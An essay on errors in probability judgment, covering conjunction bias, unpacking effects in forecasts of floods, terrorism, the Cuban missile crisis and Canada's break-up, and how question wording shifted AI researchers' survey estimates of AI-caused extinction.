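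Everyone in these groups estimated both the heart attacks and the combination, so, unlike the flood students, they could notice the conflict. In *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021) found that counts alone did not remove the error in a between-subjects comparison of 1,032 people, where nobody saw both descriptions. Those who estimated how many of 100 people like Linda were bank tellers gave an average of 10, while those who estimated how many were "bank tellers and feminists" gave an average of 19.

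The more promising remedy for disaster forecasts is therefore to have each person judge both the broad event and the detailed scenario. A forecaster who has just given a diplomatic break a probability of 0.14% can see that a break with an invasion must be less likely. This makes the two answers consistent, though 0.14% may be too low. Counts are also awkward for such rare events, because a forecaster who imagines 100 versions of 1983 can only express a probability of 0.14% as zero.

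### Replications

*Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* ranks the conjunction error among the most reliable findings in research on judgment. However, its frequency varies considerably. Costello and Watts report error rates from 10% to 50% in experiments that remove the confusing features of the Linda problem.

Whether the error appears also depends on the problem. Besides the Linda problem, Chandrashekar and colleagues tested one about James, a rebellious college dropout from a family of artists. People estimated that 18 of 100 people like him were Republicans and that 15 were "Republicans and artists", so the error did not appear. Changing "and" to "and are", which keeps the phrase from being read as two separate groups, made almost no difference in either problem.

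Ludwin-Peery (2020), in *Limited Domain Structure for Conjunction Errors*, repeated four of the 1983 problems with 100 people recruited online and 100 students at New York University. In the heart-attack problem, the closest of the four to the flood question, people again judged the combination of age and heart attack more probable than a heart attack alone, by about 5 percentage points in the online group and 9 among the students. In a problem about a runner, 76% of students in 1983 had ranked a fast second half together with a sub-four-minute mile above one of the two alone, but both new groups gave the combination a lower average probability than that one alone.

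Ludwin-Peery also examined whether people who made large errors on one problem made them on others. In a study of 200 students, errors on two similar heart-attack problems had a correlation of 0.71 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Their correlations with errors on the Linda problem were only about 0.1. The difference supports the distinction between a detail that fits a person and a detail that explains an outcome. Findings about Linda, including those on counts and the word "and", may therefore not apply to an earthquake and a flood.

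### Later experiments on flood risk

Later researchers varied how they presented a flood risk without adding a cause. Keller, Siegrist and Gutscher (2006) found in *The Role of the Affect and Availability Heuristics in Risk Communication* that people perceived more danger when the information covered a longer period, such as 30 years, than when it covered one year. If a house has a 1% chance of flooding each year, independently of other years, its chance of flooding at least once in 30 years is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. Both figures describe the same hazard, but 26% sounds far more serious.

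In another study by Keller and colleagues, people who had looked at photographs of houses in a flooded region perceived a greater risk than a control group. The photographs showed the effects of a flood but gave no evidence of how often floods happen. The researchers attribute the rise to fear, which may also make floods easier to bring to mind. This mechanism differs from a causal link, although a detailed scenario could easily involve both.

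How a flood risk is expressed can also change how people interpret past floods. The American Meteorological Society's *With Floods or Baseball, It's a Game of Percentages* describes an experiment in which students judged how likely another flood was soon. Students given no numbers saw a greater threat if the last flood was only a year ago. Those given a return period, the average time between floods of a certain size, tended to make the opposite mistake and think a flood was due after a long gap. Students given the percentage chance were the least prone to either mistake.

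## Terrorist attacks and insurance against them

The amount people would pay for insurance is an indirect measure of how likely they think a disaster is, because a policy is worth more to a buyer who expects it to pay out. In *Framing, Probability Distortions, and Insurance Decisions*, Johnson, Hershey and colleagues (1993) asked people what they would pay for flight insurance. One policy covered terrorism, another mechanical failure, and a third death for any reason. On average, people offered the terrorism policy would pay more than people offered the policy that covered any reason.

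The any-reason policy covers every death that the terrorism policy covers, and others too. The three policies can be ranked in six ways without ties, but four of those make no sense because they put a narrow policy above the broad one. The two narrow policies can come in either order. For example, a buyer might pay more for terrorism cover than for mechanical-failure cover because he expects the airline to compensate his family after a mechanical failure but not after an attack.

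The prices of the two narrow policies also should not add up to more than the price of the broad one, at least for small premiums, because no death falls under both narrow policies. Comparing that sum with the broad price would test the effect of splitting an event into parts. Comparing the terrorism policy with the one covering any reason is closer to the flood and earthquake example, since naming terrorism narrows the event and still raises the price.

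Johnson and colleagues also asked about hospital insurance. People would pay more for a policy covering hospitalization for "any disease or accident" than for one covering it "for any reason". The first description unpacks the second only partly, because it has no residual category for other reasons, such as childbirth. The policy with the longer description therefore covers slightly less and should cost slightly less.

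### What a premium measures

A premium depends on more than probability. As a rough model,

price = probability × payout + value of peace of mind

Suppose one flight insurance policy pays $100,000 for death from any cause, and another pays the same amount only for death from terrorism. A buyer puts the chance of dying on the flight at 1 in 50,000 for any cause and 1 in 200,000 for terrorism, so the expected payout is $2 for the first policy and $0.50 for the second. If he dreads terrorism and would pay $5 for the terrorism policy, $4.50 of that is for peace of mind. But the any-cause policy protects him against terrorism just as well, so it should be worth at least $6.50 to him, the $2 expected payout plus the same $4.50.

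Fear can therefore explain why people pay a lot for terrorism cover, but it can't explain on its own why they pay less for a policy that covers "any reason", including terrorism. Thephrase "any reason" must also fail to arouse that fear, presumably because it doesn't bring terrorism to mind as strongly. Fear and attention probably both contribute to the flight result. The hospital result is easier to explain by attention alone, though the word "disease" is not emotionally neutral.

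The premiums also can't show that the two groups disagreed about any probability. Both might have given the same chance of a terrorist attack if asked.

The average amount people will pay for insurance can also rise when only a few of them change their view of the risk. *High Stakes Decision Making*, a review of how people handle unlikely but severe losses, describes laboratory experiments in which many people bid nothing for insurance, apparently because they thought the loss too improbable to worry about. Suppose half of a group would pay $20 for a flight policy and the other half nothing, for an average of $10. If adding the word "terrorism" leads one in five of those who would have paid nothing to pay $20, the average rises to $12, even though everybody else's view of the risk is unchanged.

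The review also cites a study of risky managerial decisions in which only 22% of participants asked for information about probabilities. When the researchers gave another group precise probabilities, fewer than 20% mentioned probability while thinking aloud. McGraw, Todorov and Kunreuther (2011) cite similar evidence about a chemical plant. People could not tell how safe the plant was relative to other plants when its annual chance of a catastrophic accident ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1 million. If a hundredfold difference has so little effect on people's judgments, people pricing a flight policy may pay little attention to how much more likely death from any cause is than death from terrorism.

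The difference between the groups may be reasonable, because the offer of terrorism insurance is itself some evidence of danger. A company that sells it must think there is something to insure against. Doctors might take a similar hint from a list of diagnoses. People who saw only the any-reason policy did not get this evidence. It would still be a mistake for one person to put a higher price on the terrorism policy than on the any-reason policy.

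### Terrorism cover before and after September 2001

Johnson and colleagues studied hypothetical purchases, but they used examples from insurance markets to argue that people make the same errors with real money. The market for terrorism insurance later changed in a way that looks like a large unpacking effect. According to *Terrorism Losses and All* (2012), before the September 11, 2001 attacks American insurers covered terrorism as part of standard "all perils" policies, for almost no extra premium. Regulators paid little or no attention to what a terrorist loss would do to insurers' reserves. After the attacks, firms that wanted the protection had to buy a policy that specifically named terrorism. The price was very high, and some firms could not find a seller at any price.

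"All perils" is a packed description, and it seems to have made the people whose job was to price the risk of terrorism overlook it. The change in price is still weak evidence about wording, because the attacks gave insurers good reason to think a very large loss was possible and would have raised the price even under the old wording. The low price before 2001 is more informative. Insurers could charge almost nothing for terrorism without thinking it impossible, because the policy did not mention it.

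### Stated probabilities of an attack

Dread of an attack can reasonably affect how much a person would pay for terrorism insurance, because insurance offers peace of mind as well as a payout. It should not affect the person's estimate of the attack's probability, since someone can dread an attack and still say that it has a one in a million chance of happening.

David Mandel (2005), a psychologist who has worked extensively with intelligence analysts, found in *Are Risk Assessments of a Terrorist Attack Coherent?* that such assessments are often incoherent, meaning that they break the rules of probability.

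A test called Consistency in Risk Perception, which *Cognitive Abilities, Monitoring Confidence, and Control Thresholds Explain Individual Differences* describes, applies several of these rules to one person's answers. Participants rate the probability that each of ten events will happen to them in the next year, then in the next five years. They get a point for each of the following:

| Rule | Example | Points available |
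|---|---|---|
| A longer period is at least as risky as a shorter one it includes | Death in a terrorist attack within one year, and within five | 10 |
| A part is no more probable than the whole | Death in a terrorist attack, and death from any cause | 6 |
| An event and its complement add up to 100% | Having a car accident, and being accident-free | 4 |

The same person answers all twenty questions, so a lost point means that person's own answers contradict each other, though people may also notice a conflict and avoid it. The test doesn't compare packed and unpacked descriptions of the same event.

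As with the weather questions, a high score says little about accuracy, because somebody who answers 50% every time gets all 20 points.

Adding the judged probabilities of attack and no attack is a poor test for fear, because fear that affects both groups equally doesn't change the total. For example, if calm people would give an attack 30% and no attack 70%, and fear raises the first answer to 50% and lowers the second to 50%, the total is 100% either way.

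Asking the questions in different orders has a similar limit. If people judge "a terrorist attack" more probable after rating bombings and hijackings separately, the earlier questions may have reminded them of ways an attack could happen, but may also have frightened them. To separate the two effects, a researcher could remind people of an example that is as easy to think of but less alarming, such as a small attack on an empty building.

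### Intelligence analysts

Mandel has since studied intelligence analysts, who judge such risks for a living. In *Instruction in Information Structuring Improves Bayesian Judgment in Intelligence Analysts*, Mandel (2015) found that analysts were better at updating a probability on new evidence after they were taught to structure the information. The study also shows why judged probabilities can fail to add up to 100% even without packing.

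The error he examined is the inverse fallacy, in which people confuse the probability of a hypothesis given the evidence with the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis. Suppose half the people on a watch list belong to an armed group, and an analyst learns that one of them has made a certain journey. In this invented example, 80% of members and 40% of non-members have made it. The correct probability that he is a member is

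0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4) = 67%

and the probability that he is not is 33%. An analyst who commits the inverse fallacy answers 80% and 40%, for a total of 120%. If only 30% of members and 20% of non-members have made the journey, the correct answers are 60% and 40%, but the fallacy gives 30% and 20%, for a total of 50%.

The total can therefore be too high or too low, depending on the evidence. Mandel calculates that the two answers added up to 0.916 on average in an earlier experiment he ran with Gaëlle Villejoubert. He calls this subadditivity because the sum is less than 1, but in support theory the term is superadditivity.

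These problems included all the relevant numbers, so analysts didn't have to search their memories for ways an attack could happen, and the material gave them little reason to be afraid. The analysts learned to organize the numbers, which is encouraging but doesn't show that the same lesson would keep a longer list of threats from affecting a forecast.

Another approach is to give less weight to people whose probability judgments are incoherent. A forecaster whose probabilities for attack and no attack add up to 100% would count for more than one whose probabilities add up to 140%. *The Wisdom of the Coherent* (Mandel and colleagues, 2024) reports that weighting judgments this way makes the combined judgment more accurate. This helps only if more coherent forecasters also tend to know more about the subject.

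### How fear could raise the figure

Researchers have proposed two ways in which fear might matter, with different predictions about the probabilities people state. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls one of them probability neglect, in which strong emotion makes people focus on how bad an outcome would be and disregard its probability. The risk analyst William Burns writes in Cato Unbound's *The Path Well Taken* (2009) that after an attack the public concentrates on the possible consequences and overreacts to tiny probabilities of future harm. In an experiment by Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, the amount people would pay to avoid a painful electric shock rose only modestly when its probability went from 1% to 99%.

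The other is the affect heuristic, which Paul Slovic and others have studied. People use their feeling about a hazard as evidence of how risky it is, so a hazard that feels dreadful seems likely.

Under probability neglect, a frightened person may pay too much for terrorism insurance but still give a sensible probability when asked. Under the affect heuristic, fear also raises the probability they give. Researchers can distinguish the two by asking people for probabilities, but not from premiums alone.

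Americans gave high estimates of their risk from terrorism after September 2001. The Washington Post's *More Afraid Than We Should Be* (2003) describes surveys in which people put the chance that a terrorist attack would directly affect them in the next year at 20%, and the chance for the "average American" at 48%. Even the lower figure implies that more than 50 million people would be directly affected within a year. The two figures also conflict, because the average American's risk is the average of everyone's own risk. Optimism about one's own chances seems to explain the gap better than fear for oneself, which should raise the personal figure most.

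Researchers can't tell from a high probability estimate whether fear or memory raised it. For *Judged Terror Risk and Proximity to the World Trade Center* (2003), Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues surveyed a nationally representative sample of 973 Americans in November 2001. They asked for the probability of five terror-related events and three routine risks, such as other violent crime, in the next 12 months. Answers about terrorism differed depending on whether people lived within 100 miles of the World Trade Center, but answers about routine risks did not. People near New York may have been more frightened or remembered the attacks more vividly. They may also have reasoned, sensibly, that terrorists were likely to choose New York again.

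*Evolving Judgments of Terror Risks* (Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2005) followed a national sample from late 2001 to late 2002. In its experiment, material that made people afraid raised their estimates of the risk, while material that made them angry lowered those estimates. The emotions also changed what people remembered of their earlier judgments.

Anger about terrorism lowered people's estimates, even though it also brings terrorism to mind. That is hard to explain if estimates depend only on how easily attacks come to mind, so the result supports the affect heuristic, although the two kinds of material may have reminded people of different facts. It also means that dread influences stated probabilities more than it should. But the experiment changed people's emotions and not the description of the attack, so it can't show how much of an unpacking effect comes from fear.

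Viscusi and Zeckhauser's *Sacrificing Civil Liberties* reports a spring 2002 survey that asked Harvard law students for a best estimate of the risk from terrorism, along with lower and upper bounds. The students feared very severe worst cases, but their best estimates were closer to their lower bounds than to their upper ones, which suggests that the influence of fear on stated probabilities has limits. Viscusi and Zeckhauser also found strong embeddedness effects, in which the figure people give for a risk depends on whether they judge it alone or as part of a larger one. Like the flight premiums, these effects suggest that people's answers depend too little on how broad the event is.

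*Perception of Risk and Terrorism-Related Behavior Change*, a study of 263 people, found that those who did worse on probabilistic reasoning tasks perceived a higher risk from terrorism. One task tested for the conjunction error, which also predicted changes in behaviour indirectly, through perceived risk. These correlations may arise because poor reasoning inflates perceived risk, or because frightened people reason less carefully.

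An experiment could measure how much fear contributes to the unpacking effect. One group would read "a terrorist attack" and another would read a complete list of kinds of attack, and half of each group would do a calming task before estimating the probability. If the list raised the estimate by 10 percentage points among people who were not calmed and by 4 among those who were, fear would account for about 6 of the 10 points. If the list raised it by 10 points with or without the calming task, memory and attention would be the better explanation.

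### When estimates fall and caution rises

Some evidence suggests that people don't always act on their beliefs about an attack. Hsee, Welch and colleagues' "risk-as-feelings" hypothesis holds that people's emotional reactions to a risk often differ from their own assessment of it, and that when they do, the emotions often drive behaviour.

Barron and Yechiam (2009), in *The Coexistence of Overestimation and Underweighting of Rare Events*, found that people's judgments of risk diverged from their choices in three laboratory experiments and a field study of suicide bombings. Immediately after a bombing, people thought another was less likely, but their choices became more cautious. A researcher who inferred probabilities from their behaviour would have concluded that their estimates had risen.

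Feelings may influence public spending in a similar way. In experiments by McGraw and colleagues, the budgets people set for preventing terrorism depended on how severe an attack would be and how upsetting they found it, but largely not on how likely it was, as probability neglect predicts. So a longer description of an attack could lead people to ask for a larger budget by making the attack more upsetting, without raising its judged probability.

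Questions about "perceived risk" are hard to interpret for the same reason. The answer can go up because an attack seems more probable or because it seems more severe. *A Terrible Future*, a study of whether imagining attacks affects how risky terrorism seems, asked people how they perceived the risk of six kinds of attack abroad, including a bomb in a public place and a hijacked flight, and combined the answers into one index. Its authors acknowledge that some influences may affect perceived probability or perceived severity but not both.

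In the theoretical paper *Underestimating Terrorism Threat*, de Vries, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and Kantorowicz argue that terrorism alerts can lead to unrealistic optimism, so that the public underestimates the risk. They give psychological reasons to expect this but no new measurements of it. If they are right, a government cannot assume that adding alarming detail to an alert will make people judge an attack more likely, even if it makes them more afraid.

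## The Cuban missile crisis and other political scenarios

In October 1962, American spy planes photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba. President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade, and the United States and the Soviet Union were close to war until the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles. Unlike someone estimating the risk of a terrorist attack next year, someone estimating how likely the missile crisis was to end in war already knows the outcome. This knowledge can make peace look more certain than it was at the time, an effect psychologists call hindsight bias.

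In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (2001), the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow examined whether more detail about the wars that never happened would weaken that sense among professional observers of world politics. In their missile-crisis experiment, the experts looked back over 16 to 29 October and judged how likely a peaceful ending had been at each point, and how likely a more violent one had been. In the control condition, they rated all the more violent endings together as one category. In the other condition, they rated six kinds of violent ending separately, and the researchers added up the answers.

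The probabilities of peace and of the packed category added up to only slightly more than 1, but the total was well above 1 when the six separate ratings replaced the packed one.

In an invented example, experts look back at 22 October and give peace a probability of 65% and all more violent endings 38%, for a total of 103%. Other experts judge six kinds of violent ending separately and give each 11%. Those add up to 66%, which brings the total with peace to 131%. None of the 11% estimates looks alarmist, but together they make a violent ending about as likely as a peaceful one.

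This is splitting, as with the doctors' diagnoses, although Tetlock and Lebow call it unpacking. The result therefore doesn't show how naming the six endings would by itself have changed the judged probability.

A total above 1 also doesn't show which answers were wrong. If hindsight had inflated the probability of peace, the total could exceed 1 even though the figures for war were about right. An estimate made during the crisis would help. Kennedy's adviser Theodore Sorensen later wrote that the president had put the chance of war at between one in three and even. But that was one man's guess, Sorensen published it after the crisis had ended peacefully, and "war" leaves out smaller clashes that would count as a more violent ending.

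### Experts who resist what-ifs

Costello and Watts's misreading account also predicts an excess here. If d is the misreading rate, dividing one category into six adds 5d to its total, or about 38 percentage points at the 7.5% rate that fits the natural-causes figures. However, the account doesn't explain why the effect of imagining other outcomes depended on how a person felt about theories.

Political scientists often explain an event as an instance of a general rule, called a covering law. One such rule is that two governments with nuclear weapons will not fight each other, because both would be destroyed. An expert who believes this can use it to explain why the missile crisis ended peacefully, but a claim that war nearly broke out threatens that explanation. Tetlock and Lebow call such a claim a close-call counterfactual. An example is the claim that Kennedy might have responded with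 air strikes after Soviet forces in Cuba shot down an American U-2 plane on 27 October.

Experts were more likely to reject close calls if they were strongly committed to a covering law and had a strong need for closure (a preference for settled explanations over open questions). These experts also resisted the exercise of imagining other endings, while more open-minded experts changed their probability estimates more.

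Experts who resist alternative histories can still imagine them when it suits their theories. In earlier studies, Tetlock (1998) found that experts, especially those with a high need for closure and simplicity, rejected close calls that undermined their view of the past but accepted ones that excused a failed forecast. For example, an expert who had wrongly predicted a coup might insist that the generals had been about to act.

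Their resistance also doesn't mean they understand probability better. Someone who gives peace 100% and each kind of war zero has answers that add up correctly, but is badly wrong if Kennedy's odds were anywhere near the truth. The open-minded expert whose answers total 131% has made an obvious mistake, but may still have a better idea of how dangerous the crisis was.

### Imagining the break-up of Canada

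Some consultants sell scenario exercises to businesses as a way to reduce overconfidence. Clients imagine a wider range of futures than usual and build a full story of how each could happen. In *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock (2005) tried the technique on political experts, who imagined different futures for the Japanese economy and for Canada, including Canada's disintegration.

Before the exercise, the experts' probabilities added up to about 100%, according to the economist Bryan Caplan's Econlib summary of the book (2006). Afterwards, every outcome seemed more likely to them, and the average expert's probabilities for Canada's possible futures added up to 158%.

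In one of Tetlock's examples, Quebec secedes, the Maritime provinces stay close to Ontario and Alberta explores closer ties with the United States. A story like this describes one particular way that Canada could break up. If experts rate each kind of break-up separately, the question has been split. The story also adds detail by joining several events with "and", as the forecasters' scenario did with the invasion of Poland.

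How much imagination contributed to the rise depends on what the experts rated beforehand. If they rated the same futures both times, the number of parts stayed the same, so neither a fixed rate of misreading nor a pull towards equal shares can explain the rise. If they first rated only a few broad possibilities, some of the 58 extra points came from splitting those possibilities into more parts.

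Steve LeCompte's review of *Expert Political Judgment* adds that the effect was worse for more detailed scenarios, which suggests that the story matters as well as the number of ratings. Scenarios of change also gained more probability than scenarios in which things stayed the same, even though Tetlock had found that forecasters already expected too much change.

The effect was stronger for experts on the topic than for dilettantes, the book's word for professionals judging matters outside their speciality. Expertise had helped the mechanics with the pruned fault tree, but they had to remember what was missing from it, whereas the political experts had to judge a scenario they were given. An expert on Canada can think of more reasons why Alberta might leave, and in support theory more reasons mean more support, which is close to the enhancement effect.

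### Foxes and hedgehogs

Tetlock divided experts into hedgehogs and foxes, a distinction he borrowed from an essay by Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs explain the world with one big idea and dislike exceptions, while foxes draw on many ideas and are more critical of their own ideas. Foxes were generally the better forecasters, partly because they learned more from their mistakes. Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that when a forecast had failed, foxes changed their beliefs by 59% of the amount that probability theory required and hedgehogs by 19%. If the evidence should have moved an expert from 60% to 40%, a typical fox would have moved to about 48% and a typical hedgehog to about 56%.

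In the scenario exercises, however, the foxes made larger errors than the hedgehogs. Caplan says that foxes who specialized in the topic were the most affected, and that the hedgehogs' habit of scoffing at strange hypotheticals protected them. A willingness to take new considerations seriously helps when people are responding to real events, but it can do harm when they are responding to a made-up story.

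This is a problem for the consultants. The exercises are supposed to help hedgehogs, who are overconfident, but they had the largest effect on the people who needed them least.

Foxes and hedgehogs also reacted differently when they learned that their probabilities added up to more than 100%. Hedgehogs tended to return to the probabilities they had given before the exercise, but foxes moved towards the relative probabilities they had reached during it. Suppose an expert first gives Canada an 80% chance of staying together and a 20% chance of breaking up. After the exercise, he gives 75% to staying together and 40%, 25% and 18% to three kinds of break-up, for a total of 158%. A hedgehog would go back to 20% for a break-up. A fox who scaled everything down in proportion to total 100% would give it 83/158, or about 53%. He would now think a break-up more likely than not, although he had learned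 nothing new about Canada.

### Accuracy after the exercise

Experts became less accurate after the exercises because they gave higher probabilities to events that did not happen. Part of this loss follows from the totals alone. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which squares the gap between each forecast and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not) and adds up the squares. Lower scores are better. If the probabilities for n outcomes exceed 100% by e in total, subtracting e/n from each one improves the score by

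e² / n

whichever outcome occurs. With four outcomes and a total of 158%, the improvement is 0.58² / 4, or about 0.08. Anyone could have obtained it without knowing anything about Canada.

The rest of the loss depends on events, and the evidence for that part is thinner, which LeCompte describes as limited. Canada stayed together, so any exercise that made a break-up seem more likely was bound to look harmful. But Quebec voters rejected independence in 1995 by only about one percentage point, and a few more votes for independence might have made the same exercise look helpful. One country's history can't settle whether a 20% chance of its breaking up was too high or too low, and thinking it could would be hindsight bias.

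### Forecasts that people misremember

Nobody knows what the right probability was for the missile crisis. Researchers can get a firmer standard by recording people's forecasts and asking them years later what they had said. Tetlock did this and found that experts remembered their forecasts as more accurate than they had been. This bias was stronger in "hedgehogs", who interpret events through one big idea, than in "foxes", who draw on many.

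According to LeCompte, an exercise in imagining other outcomes reduced the error in both groups by moving their remembered forecasts part of the way back to their original ones. Suppose an expert gave an event a 40% chance, the event happened, and he now remembers having said 70%. If the exercise brings his memory down to 55%, it has removed half of his error. This is better evidence for scenario work than the missile-crisis experiment, because the remembered figures moved towards forecasts that the experts had recorded.

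The benefit has limits. When experts rated several alternative histories they had imagined, their probabilities again totalled well over 100%, and the foxes' totals were the highest. Recalling that an event might not have happened corrects one estimate, but rating every way it might not have happened adds more estimates that can be inflated.

Tetlock and Lebow recommend asking about history in both directions. For the missile crisis, an expert would consider both why it ended peacefully and how it could have ended in war, then adjust the two answers until they are consistent. Answering both questions reveals a conflict that the expert would miss by answering only one, but it doesn't determine how to resolve that conflict.

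### Scenarios as a cure and as a cause of error

Lebow has continued to defend counterfactual history as a remedy for narrow thinking. In *Facing Nuclear War* (2023), he and a co-author argue that rigorous counterfactual analysis shows that the risk of unintended escalation in 1962 was higher than people generally assume. They also complain that current thinking about the future rarely goes beyond extrapolation.

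Lebow also helped to show that imagining wars inflates their judged probability, so he needs a way to tell a discovery from an inflated estimate. The best way is to look for evidence independent of the story. If a historian finds a document showing that officers had permission to fire, the risk was greater than scholars had thought and they should raise their estimates, but a more vivid description of how officers might have fired gives them no reason to do so. In practice, a good history contains both new evidence and vivid description, and readers may find it hard to tell which changed their minds.

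The strongest experimental evidence for teaching people to use scenarios comes from a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar, Tetlock and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned forecasters to scenario training, probability training or no training. Each course took about 45 minutes. Scenario training taught people to imagine new futures and use decision trees, but warned them not to predict too much change or let the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes add up to more than 1. Probability training taught them to look at how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and avoid overconfidence.

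Over the first year, people with scenario training were more accurate than those with no training, and people with probability training were the most accurate. The table gives average Brier scores for questions that stayed open for at least a month.

| When and how people forecast | No training | Scenario training | Probability training |
|---|---|---|---|
| First week, alone | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
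| First week, alone but seeing others' forecasts | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| First week, in teams | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Middle two weeks, alone | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Middle two weeks, alone but seeing others' forecasts | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| Middle two weeks, in teams | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

Scenario training helped most in the first week and hardly at all in the middle two weeks. Perhaps imagining possibilities is more useful when a question is new than after people have had time to gather information.

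These results don't contradict those from Canada. The training came with a warning about the error seen in the Canadian exercise, and Mellers and colleagues did not test the scenarios and the warning separately. Most of their questions had only two outcomes, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office by a certain date, so there were few possibilities to split. The questions also stayed open for 102 days on average, which leaves less room for elaborate stories than a country's long-term future does.

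To use scenarios without inflating the total, a forecaster could first estimate the probability of the broad event and then divide it among the scenarios. If Canada has a 20% chance of breaking up, the probabilities of the three kinds of break-up must add up to 20%, however vividly they are described. If one of them is a real surprise, the forecaster can raise the 20%, but must lower the chance that Canada stays together by the same amount. However, the first estimate comes from a packed description, so someone who has overlooked the main way a country could break up will start too low.

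## AI extinction asked about in several wordings

No AI catastrophe has happened yet, so we can't estimate the chance of one from past frequency, and people who want a figure often quote surveys of AI researchers. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, runs one widely quoted series. It has run four rounds, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024, each time inviting people who had published at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 round, in which 2,778 researchers took part, about 15% of those invited.

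AI Impacts gave different wordings of the same question to randomly chosen respondents, to find out how much the wording matters. In 2023 each respondent saw one of three questions about extinction:

- **General:** how likely is it that future AI advances will cause human extinction, or a disempowerment of the human species that is similarly permanent and severe?
- **Control:** how likely is it that human inability to control future advanced AI systems will cause that outcome?
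- **100 years:** how likely is it that future AI advances will cause that outcome within the next 100 years?

In a separate question, all respondents were asked to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point, meaning machines that can, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% among five long-run effects on humanity: extremely good, on balance good, more or less neutral, on balance bad, and extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of an extremely bad effect.

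The results of the latest round appeared in September 2026 in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian news site Portfolio reported figures for the general wording and for the three wordings combined.

| Question | Round | Median | Mean | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 2022 | 5% | 15.7% | 149 |
| General | 2023 | 5% | 16.2% | 1,321 |
| General | December 2024 | 10% | 18.3% | |
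| Control | 2022 | 10% | 20.5% | 162 |
| Control | 2023 | 10% | 19.4% | 661 |
| 100 years | 2023 | 5% | 14.4% | 655 |
| All three wordings | December 2024 | at least 10% | 18.2% | 1,489 |
| Outcomes, "extremely bad" | 2022 | 5% | 14% | 559 |
| Outcomes, "extremely bad" | 2023 | 5% | 9% | 2,704 |

### A narrower event with a higher figure

If humans lose control of advanced AI and die out as a result, then AI advances have caused their extinction. The general question covers that case and others, such as a group deliberately using AI to design a virus. People who saw the general question should therefore have given probabilities at least as high as those given by people who saw the control question, but they gave lower ones in both 2022 and 2023.

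This looks like the conjunction error that made a flood seem more likely when it was described as caused by an earthquake. "Inability to control" names a cause that is easy to connect with extinction, whereas "AI advances" doesn't indicate how extinction would happen.

The 100-year wording is a useful comparison because it also narrows the event, but it adds a deadline instead of a cause. Its mean was 14.4%, lower than the 16.2% for the general wording. So the researchers did lower their answers, as they should, when the extra words explained nothing. (They lowered them only slightly, as if almost 90% of the danger fell within the next century. That may be what they believed, or they may have paid little attention to the deadline.)

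The higher figure on the control question is probably not due to chance, even though different people answered each version, according to a rough check using the standard deviations that Grace and colleagues published. In 2023 the two means differed by 3.2 points, with a standard error of about 1.2, and chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a hundred surveys. In 2022 the gap was 4.8 points, but the groups were so small that chance would produce one like it about eight times in a hundred. Combining the rounds gives a gap of about 3.5 points, but its size is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 to 5.6.

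As with the flood, the gap between the two figures may understate the error. Suppose the researchers thought that loss of control would account for three quarters of these catastrophes. A 19.4% chance of catastrophe through loss of control would then imply a 25.9% chance of catastrophe from AI advances of any kind, well above the other group's 16.2%.

### Answers of 5% and 10%

The effect of the wording looks much larger in the medians than in the means, since 10% is twice 5%. In a 2025 revision of the paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that 47% of respondents put the probability at 10% or more with the general wording, and 51% did with the control wording. The median is the middle person's answer, so it reaches 10% once half the group answers 10% or more, and a difference of four people in a hundred was enough to double it.

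Such a small difference could move the median this far only because the answers cluster on round numbers, and hardly anyone answered between 5% and 10%. Since the median was 5%, at most half of the general group answered above 5%. 47% answered 10% or more, so at most about 3% of the group gave an answer in between.

The difference between 47% and 51% is also weaker evidence than the difference between the means. Its standard error is about 2.4 points, so chance alone would produce a gap that large in roughly one survey in eleven. The medians alone give little reason to think the control wording had an effect.

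When answers cluster on round numbers, the median can hide a difference between two questions as well as exaggerate one. In 2023, the outcome question and the general question both had a median of 5%, but 38% of respondents gave at least 10% on the first and 47% did on the second. The means, 9% and 16.2%, were further apart than those of any two extinction wordings.

The format of the answer may matter more than any of these wordings. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment by Karger and colleagues (2023) in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI. Their answers differed by a factor of almost a million depending on how the researchers asked. People gave much lower figures when the question included the odds of some very unlikely events as examples.

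Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely might write 1% because it is the smallest whole percentage, without considering whether one in a million is closer to their view. Grace and colleagues think a similar effect could apply to AI researchers, but that quantitative training might reduce it. They also note that respondents who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher figures, so example odds seem unlikely to make their answers fall sharply.

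### Who gave the higher answers

The control wording seems to have affected high answers more than middling ones. In both rounds, the range containing the middle half of the answers was 19 points wide for the general question and 29 points wide for the control question. The bottom of that range must lie between zero and the median, so the top must lie between 19% and 24% for the general question and between 29% and 39% for the control question. Because people tend to answer in round numbers, the tops were probably 20% and 30%.

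Some of those high answers may come from people who misread the question by taking "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" for granted. They would then be estimating the conditional probability of extinction if humans can't control advanced AI, which could reasonably be much higher.

A small minority who misread the question could have produced the whole gap. If just under 10% of the control group had answered 50% for this reason, and everybody else had averaged 16.2% like the general group, the mean would have been 19.4%. If everybody else had correctly given a lower figure, say three quarters of 16.2%, it would have taken about 19% of the group. The same doubt applies to the forecasters who judged a Soviet invasion of Poland and a break in diplomatic relations, and the survey answers can't resolve it.

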